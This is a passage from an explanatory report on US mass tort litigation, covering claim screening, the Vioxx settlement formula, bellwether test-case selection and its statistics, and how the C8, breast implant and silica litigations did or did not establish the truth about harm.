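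Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group backed by corporations and defense firms, was the most prominent advocate of stricter screening. Its members have an interest in a high estimate of how many claims are weak, and plaintiffs' lawyers have an interest in a low one. Plaintiffs' lawyers do have a reasonable explanation for some of the weak claims. If a filing deadline is close and a pharmacy or hospital is slow to send records, a lawyer may have to sue first and check later. A large docket can then accumulate claims that no one examines until a settlement has to be paid.

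In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made plaintiffs in injury MDLs produce evidence of their exposure and injury within weeks, but the Senate never passed it. Under Rule 16.1, which is much milder, the parties propose when to exchange the facts behind their claims and defenses. They also tell the judge about related cases in other courts, the motions they expect to file and any steps that might help resolve the cases. The judge then issues an initial management order.

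The rule says that judges "should" do these things, and it sets no deadline for proof and no penalty for failing to provide it. The committee's note mentions fact sheets, which are standard questionnaires about each plaintiff's use of the product and injury. It also recognizes that a judge may prefer to decide a legal question or general causation first, since collecting thousands of medical records would be wasteful if that decision ended all the claims. A judge who wants stricter screening can issue a *Lone Pine* order, named after a 1986 New Jersey landfill case, which requires plaintiffs to produce evidence of exposure, injury and often causation or face dismissal.

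### Vioxx

The litigation over Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, shows how screening and payment work in a full settlement. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after a clinical trial in people with a history of colon polyps showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Bresalier and colleagues reported the rates in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005 as 1.50 events per 100 patients per year on Vioxx and 0.78 on a placebo. Tens of thousands of people made claims, in an MDL before Judge Eldon Fallon in New Orleans and in several state courts.

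Merck said it would fight every case. It lost the first trial in August 2005, when a Texas jury awarded $253 million to the widow of a man who had taken Vioxx. State limits on punitive damages would have cut the award to about $26 million, and an appeals court later threw out the verdict because there was too little evidence that the drug had caused his death. Fallon held six trials. Merck won four and lost one, and the jury deadlocked in the other. Including state trials, Merck won roughly two-thirds of the verdicts.

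In November 2007 Merck nevertheless agreed to pay $4.85 billion, $4 billion for heart attacks and $850 million for ischemic strokes, which are caused by a blocked blood vessel. It admitted no fault and could withdraw if fewer than 85% of eligible claimants joined. Under the agreement, participating lawyers were to recommend it to all their eligible clients and, where legal ethics allowed, stop representing those who refused. Critics said this left clients with little real choice. Fallon also issued a *Lone Pine* order requiring plaintiffs who stayed out to produce an expert report on the cause of their own injury, and nearly everyone eligible joined the settlement.

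A claimant had to pass three tests, called gates:

- **Injury:** medical records had to show a heart attack or an ischemic stroke.
- **Duration:** records had to show that the claimant had received at least 30 Vioxx pills.
- **Proximity:** the timing and number of pills had to support a presumption that the claimant had taken Vioxx within 14 days before the injury.

Those who passed received points. More severe injuries and longer use earned more points, while older claimants and those with other risk factors, such as smoking, high blood pressure or diabetes, received fewer. With minor exceptions, a claimant's payment was

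payment = claimant's points × (money in the fund ÷ total points of all qualifying claimants).

If the heart attack claimants had 2 million points between them, each point would be worth $2,000, and someone with 100 points would receive $200,000. If more people qualified and the total rose to 2.5 million points, the same person would receive $160,000 for the same injury.

In a fixed fund like this one, paying unsupported claims leaves less money for other claimants, while the company pays the same total. In an uncapped settlement, the company agrees to pay a set amount for each qualifying injury, so each additional claim adds to its bill and it has more reason to check claims. The National Football League's concussion settlement was uncapped, and its amounts depended on the diagnosis, the player's age and how long he had played. A company can also make a separate deal with each law firm for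 its whole list of clients, leaving the firm to propose how to divide the money.

According to Fallon's 2010 order on lawyers' fees, about 33,000 of the roughly 50,000 people enrolled in the Vioxx settlement received payments, which averaged about $147,000 before fees and other deductions. About a third of enrolled claimants got nothing, which is consistent with the subcommittee's estimates of unsupported claims. But some of them may have taken Vioxx and had heart attacks but been unable to find old pharmacy records, and others had injuries that did not meet the agreement's definitions.

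A payment meant that the claimant had documented an injury, enough pills and the right timing, but not that Vioxx had caused the injury. If the drug multiplied the risk by 1.92, as in the clinical trial, it would account for 0.92 of every 1.92 events among similar users, or 48%. By that estimate, about half of the people Merck paid would have had their heart attack or stroke anyway, and nobody could tell which ones. The reductions for smoking and other risk factors were a crude attempt to pay less where another cause was more likely, but the two sides negotiated the size of the reductions. The 30-pill minimum was also a compromise, since Merck maintained that the trial showed a higher risk only after 18 months of use.

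The number of payments is also a poor count of the people harmed. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The settlement probably paid many people the drug had not harmed and failed to pay many more people it had harmed.

### Bankruptcy

A company facing more claims than it can pay may file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which stops trials and most discovery. In a mass injury case, the company and its creditors often agree on a plan that puts money into a trust, which then pays claimants under eligibility tests and schedules much like those in the Vioxx settlement. This approach follows the model of the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville, which filed in 1982. In 1994 Congress wrote special rules for asbestos bankruptcies, which require 75% of voting claimants to approve the plan.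 The rules also let the court direct future claims to the trust, with a representative to protect people who have not yet fallen ill.

Bankruptcy's ability to bind future and unwilling claimants also attracts financially healthy companies. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its talc liabilities into a new subsidiary, which promptly filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court held that the subsidiary was not in financial distress, and two later attempts also failed, the last in March 2025. The talc MDL is still the country's largest, partly because these attempts failed. 3M also tried to use bankruptcy, through the subsidiary that had made its earplugs, and agreed to settle two months after a judge dismissed the case.

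The Supreme Court set another limit in 2024, in a case about Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Members of the Sackler family, who owned the company, had offered billions of dollars in return for protection from opioid lawsuits. The Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot protect people who are not themselves bankrupt from lawsuits unless the potential plaintiffs consent. Parent companies, investors and executives therefore have less to gain from a subsidiary's bankruptcy than before.

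### Mass arbitration

Many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid class actions. For years this discouraged small claims, because few people would arbitrate a $100 dispute alone. Then law firms began to file thousands of individual demands at once. The company usually has to pay most of the fees for each demand, so it can owe millions of dollars before anyone considers the merits. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with about 5,000 couriers, which meant nearly $10 million in fees. The next year Amazon dropped its arbitration clause after receiving about 75,000 demands over its Echo speakers.

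Other companies kept arbitration but changed the terms, for example by having an arbitrator decide a few test cases while the rest wait. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the version adopted by Live Nation and Ticketmaster because it was too unfair to consumers. Arbitration providers have also reduced the fees companies owe at the start of a mass filing, so these filings now put less immediate pressure on companies to settle.

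Arbitration can stop a whole group of court cases before they have produced any evidence. All 15 cases in the first request to group video game addiction suits had been dismissed or paused for arbitration by the time the Panel considered the second request. The defendants in the Roblox exploitation cases planned to seek arbitration in many, if not all, of them. The Panel thought one judge could handle the arbitration motions more efficiently, partly because many plaintiffs might rely on the same federal law, which lets people alleging sexual assault or harassment stay in court.

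A person who never accepted the terms, such as a stranger attacked by a user, can usually sue in court. Children can often cancel their contracts, although courts disagree about when this frees them from an arbitration clause. Arbitration hearings are private, discovery is usually narrower than in court, and the decision binds only the parties. A company could lose hundreds of these cases without the public or a regulator seeing the documents used to decide them.

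## How test cases are chosen and what their verdicts can show

Most claims that stay in court never reach a jury. A judge with thousands of cases may hold six bellwether trials, and the lawyers will use the verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth. The accuracy of that estimate depends on who picked the cases and how many of them the parties settled or dropped before trial.

### Who picks the cases

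*Bellwether Trials in Multidistrict Litigation* (Fallon, Grabill and Wynne, 2008) favors letting the lawyers on each side nominate cases. Fallon, who ran the Vioxx litigation, and his co-authors reasoned that the lawyers know the claims best and have the staff to study them. A judge is neutral but has no time to read thousands of files, and a random draw might miss an important group. For example, if one claimant in ten had a stroke and the rest had heart attacks, six random draws would include no stroke cases 53% of the time.

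Brown, Holian and Ghosh (2014), in *Bellwether Trial Selection in Multi-District Litigation*, argue for random selection because lawyers who are free to choose will nominate the cases they expect to win. In *Bellwether Trials in Multidistrict Litigations*, Russo, Eppensteiner and Oviedo, who all work for a firm that defends companies, also favor random selection. They add that a lawyer who loses a case the other side picked can easily dismiss it as an outlier.

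Test cases are much more often nominated by the parties than drawn at random. *Estimating the Impact of Case Management in MDLs* (Helland and Yun, 2025) found that both sides helped select the cases in more than half of the bellwether programs it studied, while only 27% had any random element.

### Six trials out of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people have sued over a drug. If every case went to trial, 300 plaintiffs would win $1 million each and 700 would win nothing, so the average claim is worth $300,000 and all the claims together are worth $300 million. Nobody knows this yet, and the court has time for six trials.

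If the court draws the six at random, the average verdict would be right over many repetitions, but any one set of six can be far off. The standard error measures the typical size of the miss:

standard deviation of the claims = √(0.3 × 0.7) × $1 million ≈ $458,000

standard error = $458,000 ÷ √6 ≈ $187,000

For 1,000 claims worth $300 million in total, that error would typically be $187 million. About 12% of the time, all six plaintiffs would lose, making the claims look worthless. About 26% of the time, at least three would win, and the average verdict would be $500,000 or more.

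If each side picks three cases, and the lawyers can tell which claims are good, the plaintiffs will choose three winners and the defendant three losers. The six cases will always average $500,000, which is two-thirds higher than the average for all the claims. The defendant can lower that figure by settling the plaintiffs' three picks confidentially before trial. It then wins the three remaining trials, so the tried cases average zero. Even if it pays double for the three settlements, it spends $6 million to make claims worth $300 million look worthless.

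Cheng (2012), in *When 10 Trials Are Better than 1000*, defended picking extremes and pointed out that the best and worst cases can locate the middle of a group more efficiently than a random draw. This works if values are spread evenly. If the 1,000 claims ranged smoothly from zero to $1 million, the best and worst would average $500,000, which would be correct. Song objects that injury claims are almost never spread like this. No verdict can be lower than zero, a large share are exactly zero, and a few are enormous. Lawyers also misjudge their own cases, so the "best" picks may not be the best.

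### Larger samples, groups and strikes

More trials reduce the error slowly. It falls with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. Twenty-four random trials would reduce it to roughly $93,000, and reducing it to $50,000 would take about 80. Courts rarely hold nearly that many. Song considers fewer than a dozen trials barely enough to estimate a total settlement, but even that seems optimistic given how inaccurate an estimate from six trials can be.

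Stratified sampling is a cheaper improvement, in which the court sorts claims into groups and draws cases at random from each. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 plaintiffs have complete medical records and 60% of them would win, while only 10% of the other 600 would. If the court tries three cases from each group and weights the results by group size, the standard error drops to about $154,000. Simple random sampling would need nine trials to match that. Without the weighting, the average of the six verdicts would tend toward $350,000 instead of the true $300,000. Stratifying also addresses Fallon's worry about missing the stroke patients, but it helps little if the groups are unrelated to who wins.

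Some courts have done something similar. In litigation over Medtronic's implanted defibrillators, the judge had each side propose up to six categories of cases. The parties sorted the plaintiffs into categories, and the court drew cases at random from those categories. Each side then struck cases until three were left.

Strikes can make a random sample unrepresentative even when both sides get the same number. Plaintiffs in the Abilify litigation claimed that the psychiatric drug had made them gamble compulsively. As Russo and colleagues describe, the court drew 40 cases at random from a screened pool, and each side struck five cases in each of three rounds, leaving ten. Forty random draws from the imaginary 1,000 claims would include about 12 winners and 28 losers. A defendant with 15 strikes could remove all 12 winners, so the ten cases left after both sides' strikes would all be losers.

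When most claims are worth nothing, letting each side pick test cases overstates the average value of a claim, and letting each side strike them understates it. Russo and colleagues suggest that strikes may be the better approach, partly because plaintiffs in MDLs "tend to have far more bad cases than good ones." If they are right, strikes would help defendants but make the estimate inaccurate. The Abilify cases settled before anyone in that pool went to trial.

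Limits on where an MDL judge can hold trials shrink the pool further. In the litigation over Taxotere, a chemotherapy drug, the parties listed ten candidates from cases the judge already had the power to try, then ranked four of them. In the litigation over Invokana, a diabetes drug, the court instead directed the parties to waive their objections to trials in New Jersey. Without such waivers, even a random draw represents only the people who sued in one district. California's coordination judges don't face this limit.

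Six trials are also too few to show which facts make a claim valuable. A common rule of thumb calls for at least ten observations for each factor measured. A court would therefore need about 30 trials to learn how age, smoking and length of use separately affect verdicts. For this reason, Song wants courts to use bellwether trials only to estimate the size of the fund, and to use other information to divide it.

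Song also argues that verdicts can't settle whether a company is liable to the group as a whole. Suppose the evidence makes liability 50.1% likely in six of ten cases and 0.1% likely in the other four. Juries following the more-likely-than-not rule would find for six of the ten plaintiffs. A newspaper would report that the company had lost most of its trials, even though the average chance that it was liable is only about 30%.

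Random sampling can also mislead when many of the claims in a pool lack merit. Song calculates that if only 20 of 100 claims have merit, ten random trials will miss all 20 9.5% of the time. One suggested remedy is to keep holding trials until a set number of plaintiffs have won. That avoids a sample with no wins, but it pushes up the average verdict because the last trial is always a win. A statistician can correct for this bias, but lawyers who follow the verdicts through headlines probably won't.

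### The Bextra and Celebrex comparison

The best-known evidence on how lawyers' picks differ from other cases comes from litigation over Bextra and Celebrex, two Pfizer painkillers in the same class as Vioxx. Brown, Holian and Ghosh compared plaintiffs chosen by the lead plaintiffs' lawyers with plaintiffs drawn at random. According to Song, they judged the cases using information from earlier litigation over similar claims. A high proportion of the lawyers' picks had no underlying health conditions, which makes a plaintiff attractive because the defendant cannot blame a heart attack on diabetes or smoking when the patient has no history of either. The randomly drawn plaintiffs were "more like many other cases in the docket."

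Brown and Holian are defense lawyers whose firm represented Pfizer, and random selection favors defendants when most claims are weak. Their main finding is still believable, since plaintiffs' lawyers have a strong reason to put their healthiest clients forward and no one in the debate denies that they do it. But the comparison covers health histories and estimated values rather than verdicts. It shows that the picks were unusual, but not how much they would have distorted a settlement. It also provides less evidence about defendants' picks, which presumably favor patients whose illness had many other possible causes.

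In *A Modified Approach to Random Selection of Bellwether Cases*, Holian, Rothman and Toniatti propose a version of random selection meant to stay close to the docket's average and reduce the risk of one unrepresentative draw. Their proposal is a partial concession to Fallon, who had worried about the same risk.

### When courts tried to bind everyone

A judge who wants to use sample verdicts to decide other people's cases has to meet a much higher standard than one who only wants to encourage settlement, and few bellwether programs would meet it. Parker, in *In re Chevron*, described the thirty cases that the two sides had picked as a trial of the "best" and "worst" claims. To apply the verdicts beyond those thirty cases, Parker wrote, a court would need a sample large enough to give confidence in the result and statistical evidence that identified the important variables.

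Parker knew the subject well, because he had run the most ambitious sampling experiment in American injury law when he was a trial judge in Texas. In *Cimino v. Raymark Industries* he had 2,298 asbestos plaintiffs. He sorted them by disease, drew 160 at random and had juries set their damages, with these results after he had reduced some of the awards:

| Disease | Plaintiffs | Cases sampled | Average award |
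|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | 32 | 15 | $1,224,000 |
| Lung cancer | 186 | 25 | $545,000 |
| Other cancers | 58 | 20 | $918,000 |
| Asbestosis | 1,050 | 50 | $544,000 |
| Pleural disease | 972 | 50 | $559,000 |

Parker planned to give each remaining plaintiff the average award for their disease. In 1998 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had also decided *Chevron*, rejected the plan because the defendants were entitled to have a jury decide causation and damages for each person. Song writes that other appeals courts generally agree.

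Juries awarded slightly more on average for pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs and often causes few symptoms, than for lung cancer. Some of the lung cancer patients had probably smoked, which may have reduced their awards, and with fifty trials, some of the difference could be due to chance. Still, the sample was random, stratified and more than 25 times the size of a typical six-trial program. Its averages measured what Texas juries would award, which did not correspond to how sick the plaintiffs were.

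### Settling or dropping the inconvenient cases

General Motors sold cars with faulty ignition switches that could shut off the engine while the car was moving and keep the airbags from deploying. Sekula (2019), in *Selective Settlement and the Integrity of the Bellwether Process*, traced the first six test cases in the resulting multidistrict litigation (MDL). GM settled three confidentially. One plaintiff dropped out before trial and another halfway through. Only one case reached a verdict, and GM won it. The lawyers then lined up six more. When Sekula wrote, one of those had gone to trial, and GM had won that too.

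Judge Jesse Furman had told the parties to choose representative cases, but he acknowledged that the court "cannot police this request," according to an article on JD Supra. He also called bellwether trials "an expensive way of yielding data for settlement purposes," though he knew of no better alternative.

Sekula contrasts GM with Merck, which let all six federal Vioxx cases go to a jury. Two companies are too few to show how common selective settlement is, and the GM record doesn't prove that the three settled cases were strong. Even when a settlement is confidential, the lead plaintiffs' lawyers may know what GM paid and can use it when they negotiate. Confidential settlements are most misleading to outsiders, such as journalists, regulators and other injured drivers, who see two wins for GM and no losses.

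Plaintiffs' lawyers can also shape the record. In litigation over Zimmer's artificial knees, plaintiffs voluntarily dismissed 15 of 16 test cases, presumably to avoid losing them. The judge responded in 2016 with a *Lone Pine* order requiring plaintiffs to produce expert evidence. Helland and Yun report that more than 1,400 of about 1,700 cases were then dismissed or withdrawn, and Zimmer settled the rest confidentially.

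The Zimmer cases are hard to reconcile with Song's argument that a plaintiff with a weak claim has no reason to drop it, since trial offers at least some chance of winning. That may be true of the plaintiff, but a lawyer with several hundred other clients has a good reason to avoid a public defeat that could lower the value of all their claims.

Random selection reduces this problem because neither side can simply pick its best cases. But once discovery reveals which of the six random plaintiffs have strong cases, a defendant can still settle with them. If the court replaces each settled case with another random one, the defendant can settle the next strong case too.

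A guide from Duke Law School suggests letting plaintiffs choose the replacement whenever a defendant settles a test case. Sekula objects that plaintiffs would choose strong cases and the defendant could keep paying to settle them. Publishing the settlement amounts would give outsiders more information, but Sekula thinks companies would then offer less, and people would judge what claims were worth by those low offers.

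Sekula proposes letting parties join a bellwether program only if they agree to try every selected case. To limit their risk, the two sides would sign a high-low agreement before each trial. With limits of $200,000 and $2 million, a plaintiff who lost would still receive $200,000, and a defendant facing a $10 million verdict would pay $2 million. The verdict and the limits would both be public. The idea is sensible, but Song found no case law confirming that a court could enforce an agreement to try every case.

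The Duke guide treats cases that disappear before trial as less of a problem. It says they are still useful data, because the reasons they fail show how the wider pool might fare. That is fair for lawyers who know why a plaintiff withdrew, but people who can see only that the case is gone can't use it this way.

### Verdicts and what companies pay

The litigation over 3M's military earplugs produced an unusually long series of verdicts. In 2021 and 2022, juries heard 16 trials involving 19 service members and veterans. Thirteen of them won a total of about $265 million, and six won nothing. Plaintiffs dropped several other test cases before trial.

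The average award at trial was about $14 million per plaintiff, counting those who lost. In August 2023, 3M agreed to pay $6 billion to settle around 250,000 claims, or about $24,000 each. The average trial award was nearly 600 times as large.

No one should have expected the two figures to match. At $14 million apiece, 250,000 claims would come to $3.5 trillion, dozens of times what 3M was worth. Two of the trials accounted for $187.5 million of the total, most of it in punitive damages, which punish the company rather than compensate the plaintiff. 3M was appealing, and many of the people who settled had weaker evidence of hearing loss than those who went to trial. The verdicts showed that 3M could fight 16 trials and lose more than half of them, some very badly, but they gave almost no idea of what a typical veteran's claim was worth.

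In the litigation over Xarelto, a blood thinner that patients blamed for severe bleeding, the plaintiffs picked ten candidate cases, the defendants picked ten and Judge Fallon added twenty. The court then drew four at random. Bayer and Johnson & Johnson won all three federal trials that took place, in 2017. Two years later they agreed to pay $775 million to settle about 25,000 claims, or about $31,000 each. Xarelto users received more per claim than the earplug plaintiffs, even though the Xarelto plaintiffs had lost every federal test case.

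The injuries were different, so the two payments are not a fair test of whose claims were stronger. But a company decides how much to pay partly on the basis of legal fees, investors' worries and the chance that a later jury will award $100 million. Winning several trials does not remove those pressures, so a large settlement after a few trials is weak evidence that the trials established anything about the product.

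### Do bellwether trials cause settlements?

Lawyers and judges often say that bellwether programs help bring cases to an end. Helland and Yun tested this on 1,335 multidistrict litigations (MDLs) between 1992 and 2017, of which 38 had a bellwether program. In a year when a program was under way, the share of an MDL's cases that ended was 15 percentage points higher. They put that at a 66% increase, which implies a rise from about 23% to 38%. They compared each MDL with itself over time and controlled for its age, its size and other steps the judge had taken, such as rulings on experts.

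This support is weaker than it looks because the annual counts do not separate settlements from cases that judges dismissed or plaintiffs abandoned. The collapse of the Zimmer cases would therefore count as a success. Helland and Yun also used records of individual cases, which do list settlements separately, but courts fill these in inconsistently, and some record a settled case as dropped. The clearest finding from those records is that settlements rose consistently after *Lone Pine* orders. Helland and Yun are more guarded in their conclusion about bellwether trials.

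Timing is a bigger problem. A judge may schedule test trials because the parties have finished discovery and are already close to a deal. The trials would then appear to have ended cases that would have ended soon anyway. When Helland and Yun adjusted for this possibility, the effect of bellwether programs across all MDLs was no longer statistically significant, although they still report an increase for injury MDLs.

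The adjustment itself is shaky. Ideally, Helland and Yun would have found something that made trials more likely but had no other connection to settlement, such as random assignment of cases to judges who differ in how much they like holding test trials. But the Panel chooses MDL judges deliberately, so the adjustment depends instead on assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationship. Helland and Yun advise treating the results with caution.

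Results also varied by selection method. Across all MDLs, programs ended more cases when plaintiffs nominated the test cases or the court drew them at random. In injury MDLs, only plaintiffs' nominations were still linked to more cases ending, and programs in which defendants nominated test cases ended fewer. With 38 programs split among overlapping methods, a few unusual MDLs could produce this pattern.

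Even a solid effect on settlement would not show why the cases settled. A trial date puts pressure on both sides before the trial begins, and Helland and Yun suggest that starting a bellwether program partly signals that the judge is serious about finishing the litigation. They cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Burch, who found that only 8% of judges in a sample of product liability and sales practice MDLs took no steps to promote a settlement. If pressure is the main reason cases settle, bellwether trials could end cases quickly while the parties learn very little about what the claims are worth.

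### The people who never sued

If the court had unlimited time and tried all 1,000 drug claims from the earlier example, it would learn that 300 plaintiffs could win, but not how many people the drug had hurt. The 300 might be nearly everyone the drug harmed, or only one in a hundred of them. Some of the 300 might not have been harmed, since juries make mistakes, and some of the 700 who lost might have been harmed but lacked records or sued too late.

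Research on medical malpractice shows how many injured people can be missing from claims. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, reviewed a sample of about 30,000 New York hospital records, matched them with malpractice claims, and estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care had filed a claim. Most of the matched claims came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury. Even a perfectly random sample of those claims would have suggested that hospitals were seldom at fault, and it would have left out nearly everyone injured by negligent care.

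The share who sue will differ for other products, and widespread advertising by law firms can raise it a great deal. But people who do not sue are unlikely to resemble those who do. Some have injuries too small to interest a lawyer, some never suspect the product, and some have died without telling their families that they used it. Arbitration clauses keep others out of court. Neither random nor stratified selection can include any of these people, because a judge can draw test cases only from the cases that were filed.

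## When mass litigation found the truth about a harm and when it did not

A settlement can produce evidence about injured people who never sue if it pays for a study of everyone exposed. This happened in the litigation over C8 (also called PFOA), a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon near Parkersburg, West Virginia. Other mass litigation has been worse at finding the truth. Makers of breast implants promised billions of dollars to women with diseases that the implants probably had not caused, and thousands of workers sued over a lung disease that many of them seem not to have had. The difference depended a lot on who ran the research and whether the companies agreed to pay before or after seeing the results.

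### The C8 Science Panel

In 1984 a farming family sold DuPont some land, which the company used to dump waste from its factory. The family blamed the waste for illness in the household and the deaths of almost 300 cattle, and settled confidentially with DuPont in 2001. According to *The C8 Health Project*, the dispute produced environmental data and made people nearby more aware of the pollution. Residents of six water districts then brought a class action. Animal experiments had raised suspicions about the chemical C8, but nobody had studied a large community with C8 in its drinking water.

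In February 2005, a West Virginia court approved a settlement that left the question of general causation to three epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, instead of a trial. The two sides chose the panel together, and DuPont paid for its work. For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link" with C8. *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health* (Steenland et al., 2020) explains that this meant it was more probable than not that exposure had contributed to the disease.

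If the panel found a link between C8 and a disease, DuPont could no longer deny in class members' lawsuits that C8 can cause that disease, according to *The C8 Science Panel*, a page by the class's lawyers at Hill Peterson Carper Bee & Deitzler. Class members could not sue over a disease if the panel found no link, the West Virginia Record reported. Both sides accepted these terms before they knew the results.

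The research began with a survey that enrolled 69,030 people between August 2005 and August 2006. All had spent at least a year living, working or going to school in the contaminated districts. Each received $400 for filling out a long questionnaire and giving blood, according to *Predictors of PFOA Levels in a Community Surrounding a Chemical Plant*. *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) Exposures and Incident Cancers among Adults* estimates that about 81% of the adults then living in the districts took part. Of the adults surveyed, 74% agreed to further contact, and the panel interviewed 82% of those, or about 61% of all the adults surveyed. The panel estimated each person's past exposure from where they had lived and how much C8 the factory had released.

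This design avoided the main problems with evidence from lawsuits. The survey covered healthy people as well as sick ones, and *Serum Perfluorinated Compound Concentration and Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Children* notes that participants did not know their exposure when they enrolled. Sick people may still have been more eager to sign up, but the panel mostly compared heavily exposed residents with lightly exposed ones, and extra sick volunteers at every level of exposure would not create a trend between the levels. *Ulcerative Colitis and Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) in a Highly Exposed Population*, one of 11 studies the panel carried out over five years, found that the most exposed quarter of people developed the disease at nearly three times the rate of the least exposed quarter.

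Nobody knows how many people were eligible for the survey, because many had moved away. The survey also could not enroll anyone C8 had already killed, a gap the panel partly filled with records on 6,026 DuPont workers that the company had compiled for a study of deaths.

In 2011 and 2012 the C8 Science Panel reported probable links between C8 and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure caused by pregnancy. The panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) found no probable link with any other cancer it considered. Class members lost the right to sue over the rest of the more than 50 diseases the panel considered.

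About 3,550 people pursued claims in an MDL in Ohio. According to Cory Watson, a plaintiffs' law firm, Judge Edmund Sargus ruled that they did not have to prove their own dose was high enough for the panel's findings to apply. DuPont could still argue that something else had caused a particular person's cancer. The three juries that found against the company therefore never decided whether C8 can cause cancer, so their verdicts add nothing to the panel's evidence on that point. In February 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $670.7 million, an average of about $189,000 per claim.

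Later research has mostly supported the panel, but not strongly. Steenland and colleagues, who include former panel members, concluded that the evidence was supportive but not definitive for kidney and testicular cancer, and uneven for thyroid disease. Their caution is believable because they had a reason to defend their earlier work. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans, largely because of animal experiments and evidence about how the chemical affects human cells, though it considered the evidence from human populations limited.

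### Breast implants

Silicone breast implants went on sale in the 1960s, before federal law required manufacturers to show that medical devices were safe. By the early 1990s about a million American women had them. Some developed lupus, scleroderma or other autoimmune diseases, and doctors published reports of individual cases. These reports could not show that implants caused the diseases, because some of the million women would have developed them without implants.

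Juries reached verdicts before anyone had done a good study of the question. In December 1991 a San Francisco jury awarded Mariann Hopkins about $7.3 million against Dow Corning, the leading manufacturer. The next month David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asked companies to stop selling the implants, and in April 1992 the agency restricted them mainly to reconstructive surgery. Kessler acted because manufacturers had not proved the implants safe, not because the FDA had found them dangerous. In December 1992 a Houston jury awarded another woman $25 million.

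In the spring of 1994 the main manufacturers of breast implants agreed to a $4.25 billion settlement. That June, researchers at the Mayo Clinic published a comparison of 749 women who had implants with 1,498 who did not, and found no increase in autoimmune and related diseases. The study was too small to rule out an increase in rare diseases. The researchers calculated that to detect a doubling of scleroderma, they would have needed to follow about 62,000 women with implants for ten years.

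More than 400,000 women registered for the settlement, far more than the fund could pay at the promised rates. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995, and the deal collapsed. Other manufacturers later offered women smaller payments, and Dow Corning agreed in 1998 to a $3.2 billion plan.

Judge Sam Pointer, who ran the implant MDL, had appointed four scientists in 1996 under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, which lets a judge choose experts who work for neither side. They reviewed existing research but, unlike the C8 panel, did not enroll patients of their own. In late 1998 they reported no convincing evidence that implants caused the diseases. The Institute of Medicine reached the same conclusion in *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999), a report Congress requested.

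Some evidence did support the plaintiffs. A 1996 study of nearly 400,000 female health professionals found a 24% higher rate of autoimmune and similar diseases among women with implants, but the women reported their own diagnoses while the lawsuits were in the news. The Institute of Medicine also found that implants often ruptured, became infected or caused painful scar tissue, and that many women needed more surgery. The implants did injure women, then, but the largest payments in the 1994 settlement were for the autoimmune and similar diseases.

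The scientists of the 1990s also left some safety questions unanswered. Regulators later linked some breast implants, mostly textured ones, to a rare lymphoma, and Allergan recalled its textured models in 2019.

### Silica

Nobody disputes that breathing fine silica dust can scar the lungs and kill people, but the silica MDL raised the question of whether the plaintiffs were ill. In Mississippi, where most of the claims originated, people filed 76 silicosis claims in 2001 and 10,642 in 2002. A sudden epidemic would have been very surprising, because silicosis usually takes years to develop and national deaths from it had fallen from 1,157 in 1968 to 187 in 1999.

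About 10,000 plaintiffs' silicosis claims went to Janis Jack, a federal judge in Texas who had once worked as a nurse. Jack required each plaintiff to fill out a fact sheet listing their doctors. More than 9,000 fact sheets named roughly 8,000 doctors, but only 12 of those doctors had diagnosed the disease. Those 12 had worked with law firms and with companies that the firms hired to screen former workers for lawsuits, and none was a plaintiff's regular physician.

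In October 2004 defense lawyers questioned one of the 12, George Martindale, whose name was on the diagnoses of 3,617 plaintiffs. Martindale testified that he had not meant to diagnose any of them. He thought he was giving a second opinion on X-rays that another doctor had already used to make a diagnosis. Jack then called the other doctors and the screening companies to testify in February 2005.

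About 60% of the plaintiffs had previously filed claims for asbestosis, which usually looks different from silicosis on an X-ray. A person can have both diseases, but specialists rarely see it. One doctor, Ray Harron, had helped diagnose about 6,350 of the silica plaintiffs. He had read some people's X-rays as showing asbestosis for an asbestos claim and silicosis for a silica claim. Jack wrote in June 2005 that the diagnoses had been "manufactured for money." She found that federal courts lacked jurisdiction over nearly all the cases and sent them back to state courts, where most failed.

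Grouping the claims made the problem visible. A single plaintiff with an X-ray and a doctor's signature would have looked ordinary, but these 9,000 plaintiffs shared the same 12 doctors. The fact sheets and a few days of testimony were enough for Jack to see the problem without a new study.

We can learn little from the Texas scandal about how dangerous silica is. Since 2019, California health officials have identified hundreds of silicosis cases among people who cut engineered stone for kitchen countertops. A judge or regulator who remembered only the scandal might have been too slow to believe that these cases were real.

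### How judges screen experts

In the two most recent disputes over drugs, judges had to decide whether juries should hear the plaintiffs' scientists at all. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The expert used reliable principles and methods.
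- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Under Rule 702, a judge who thinks an epidemiologist's conclusion is probably wrong may still have to let the jury hear it because the method was sound. The hard cases involve an expert who uses a respectable method badly. Too many judges had been leaving that problem to juries, so in 2023 federal rule-makers amended the rule to emphasize that the judge must decide whether the expert applied the method reliably.

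### Zantac

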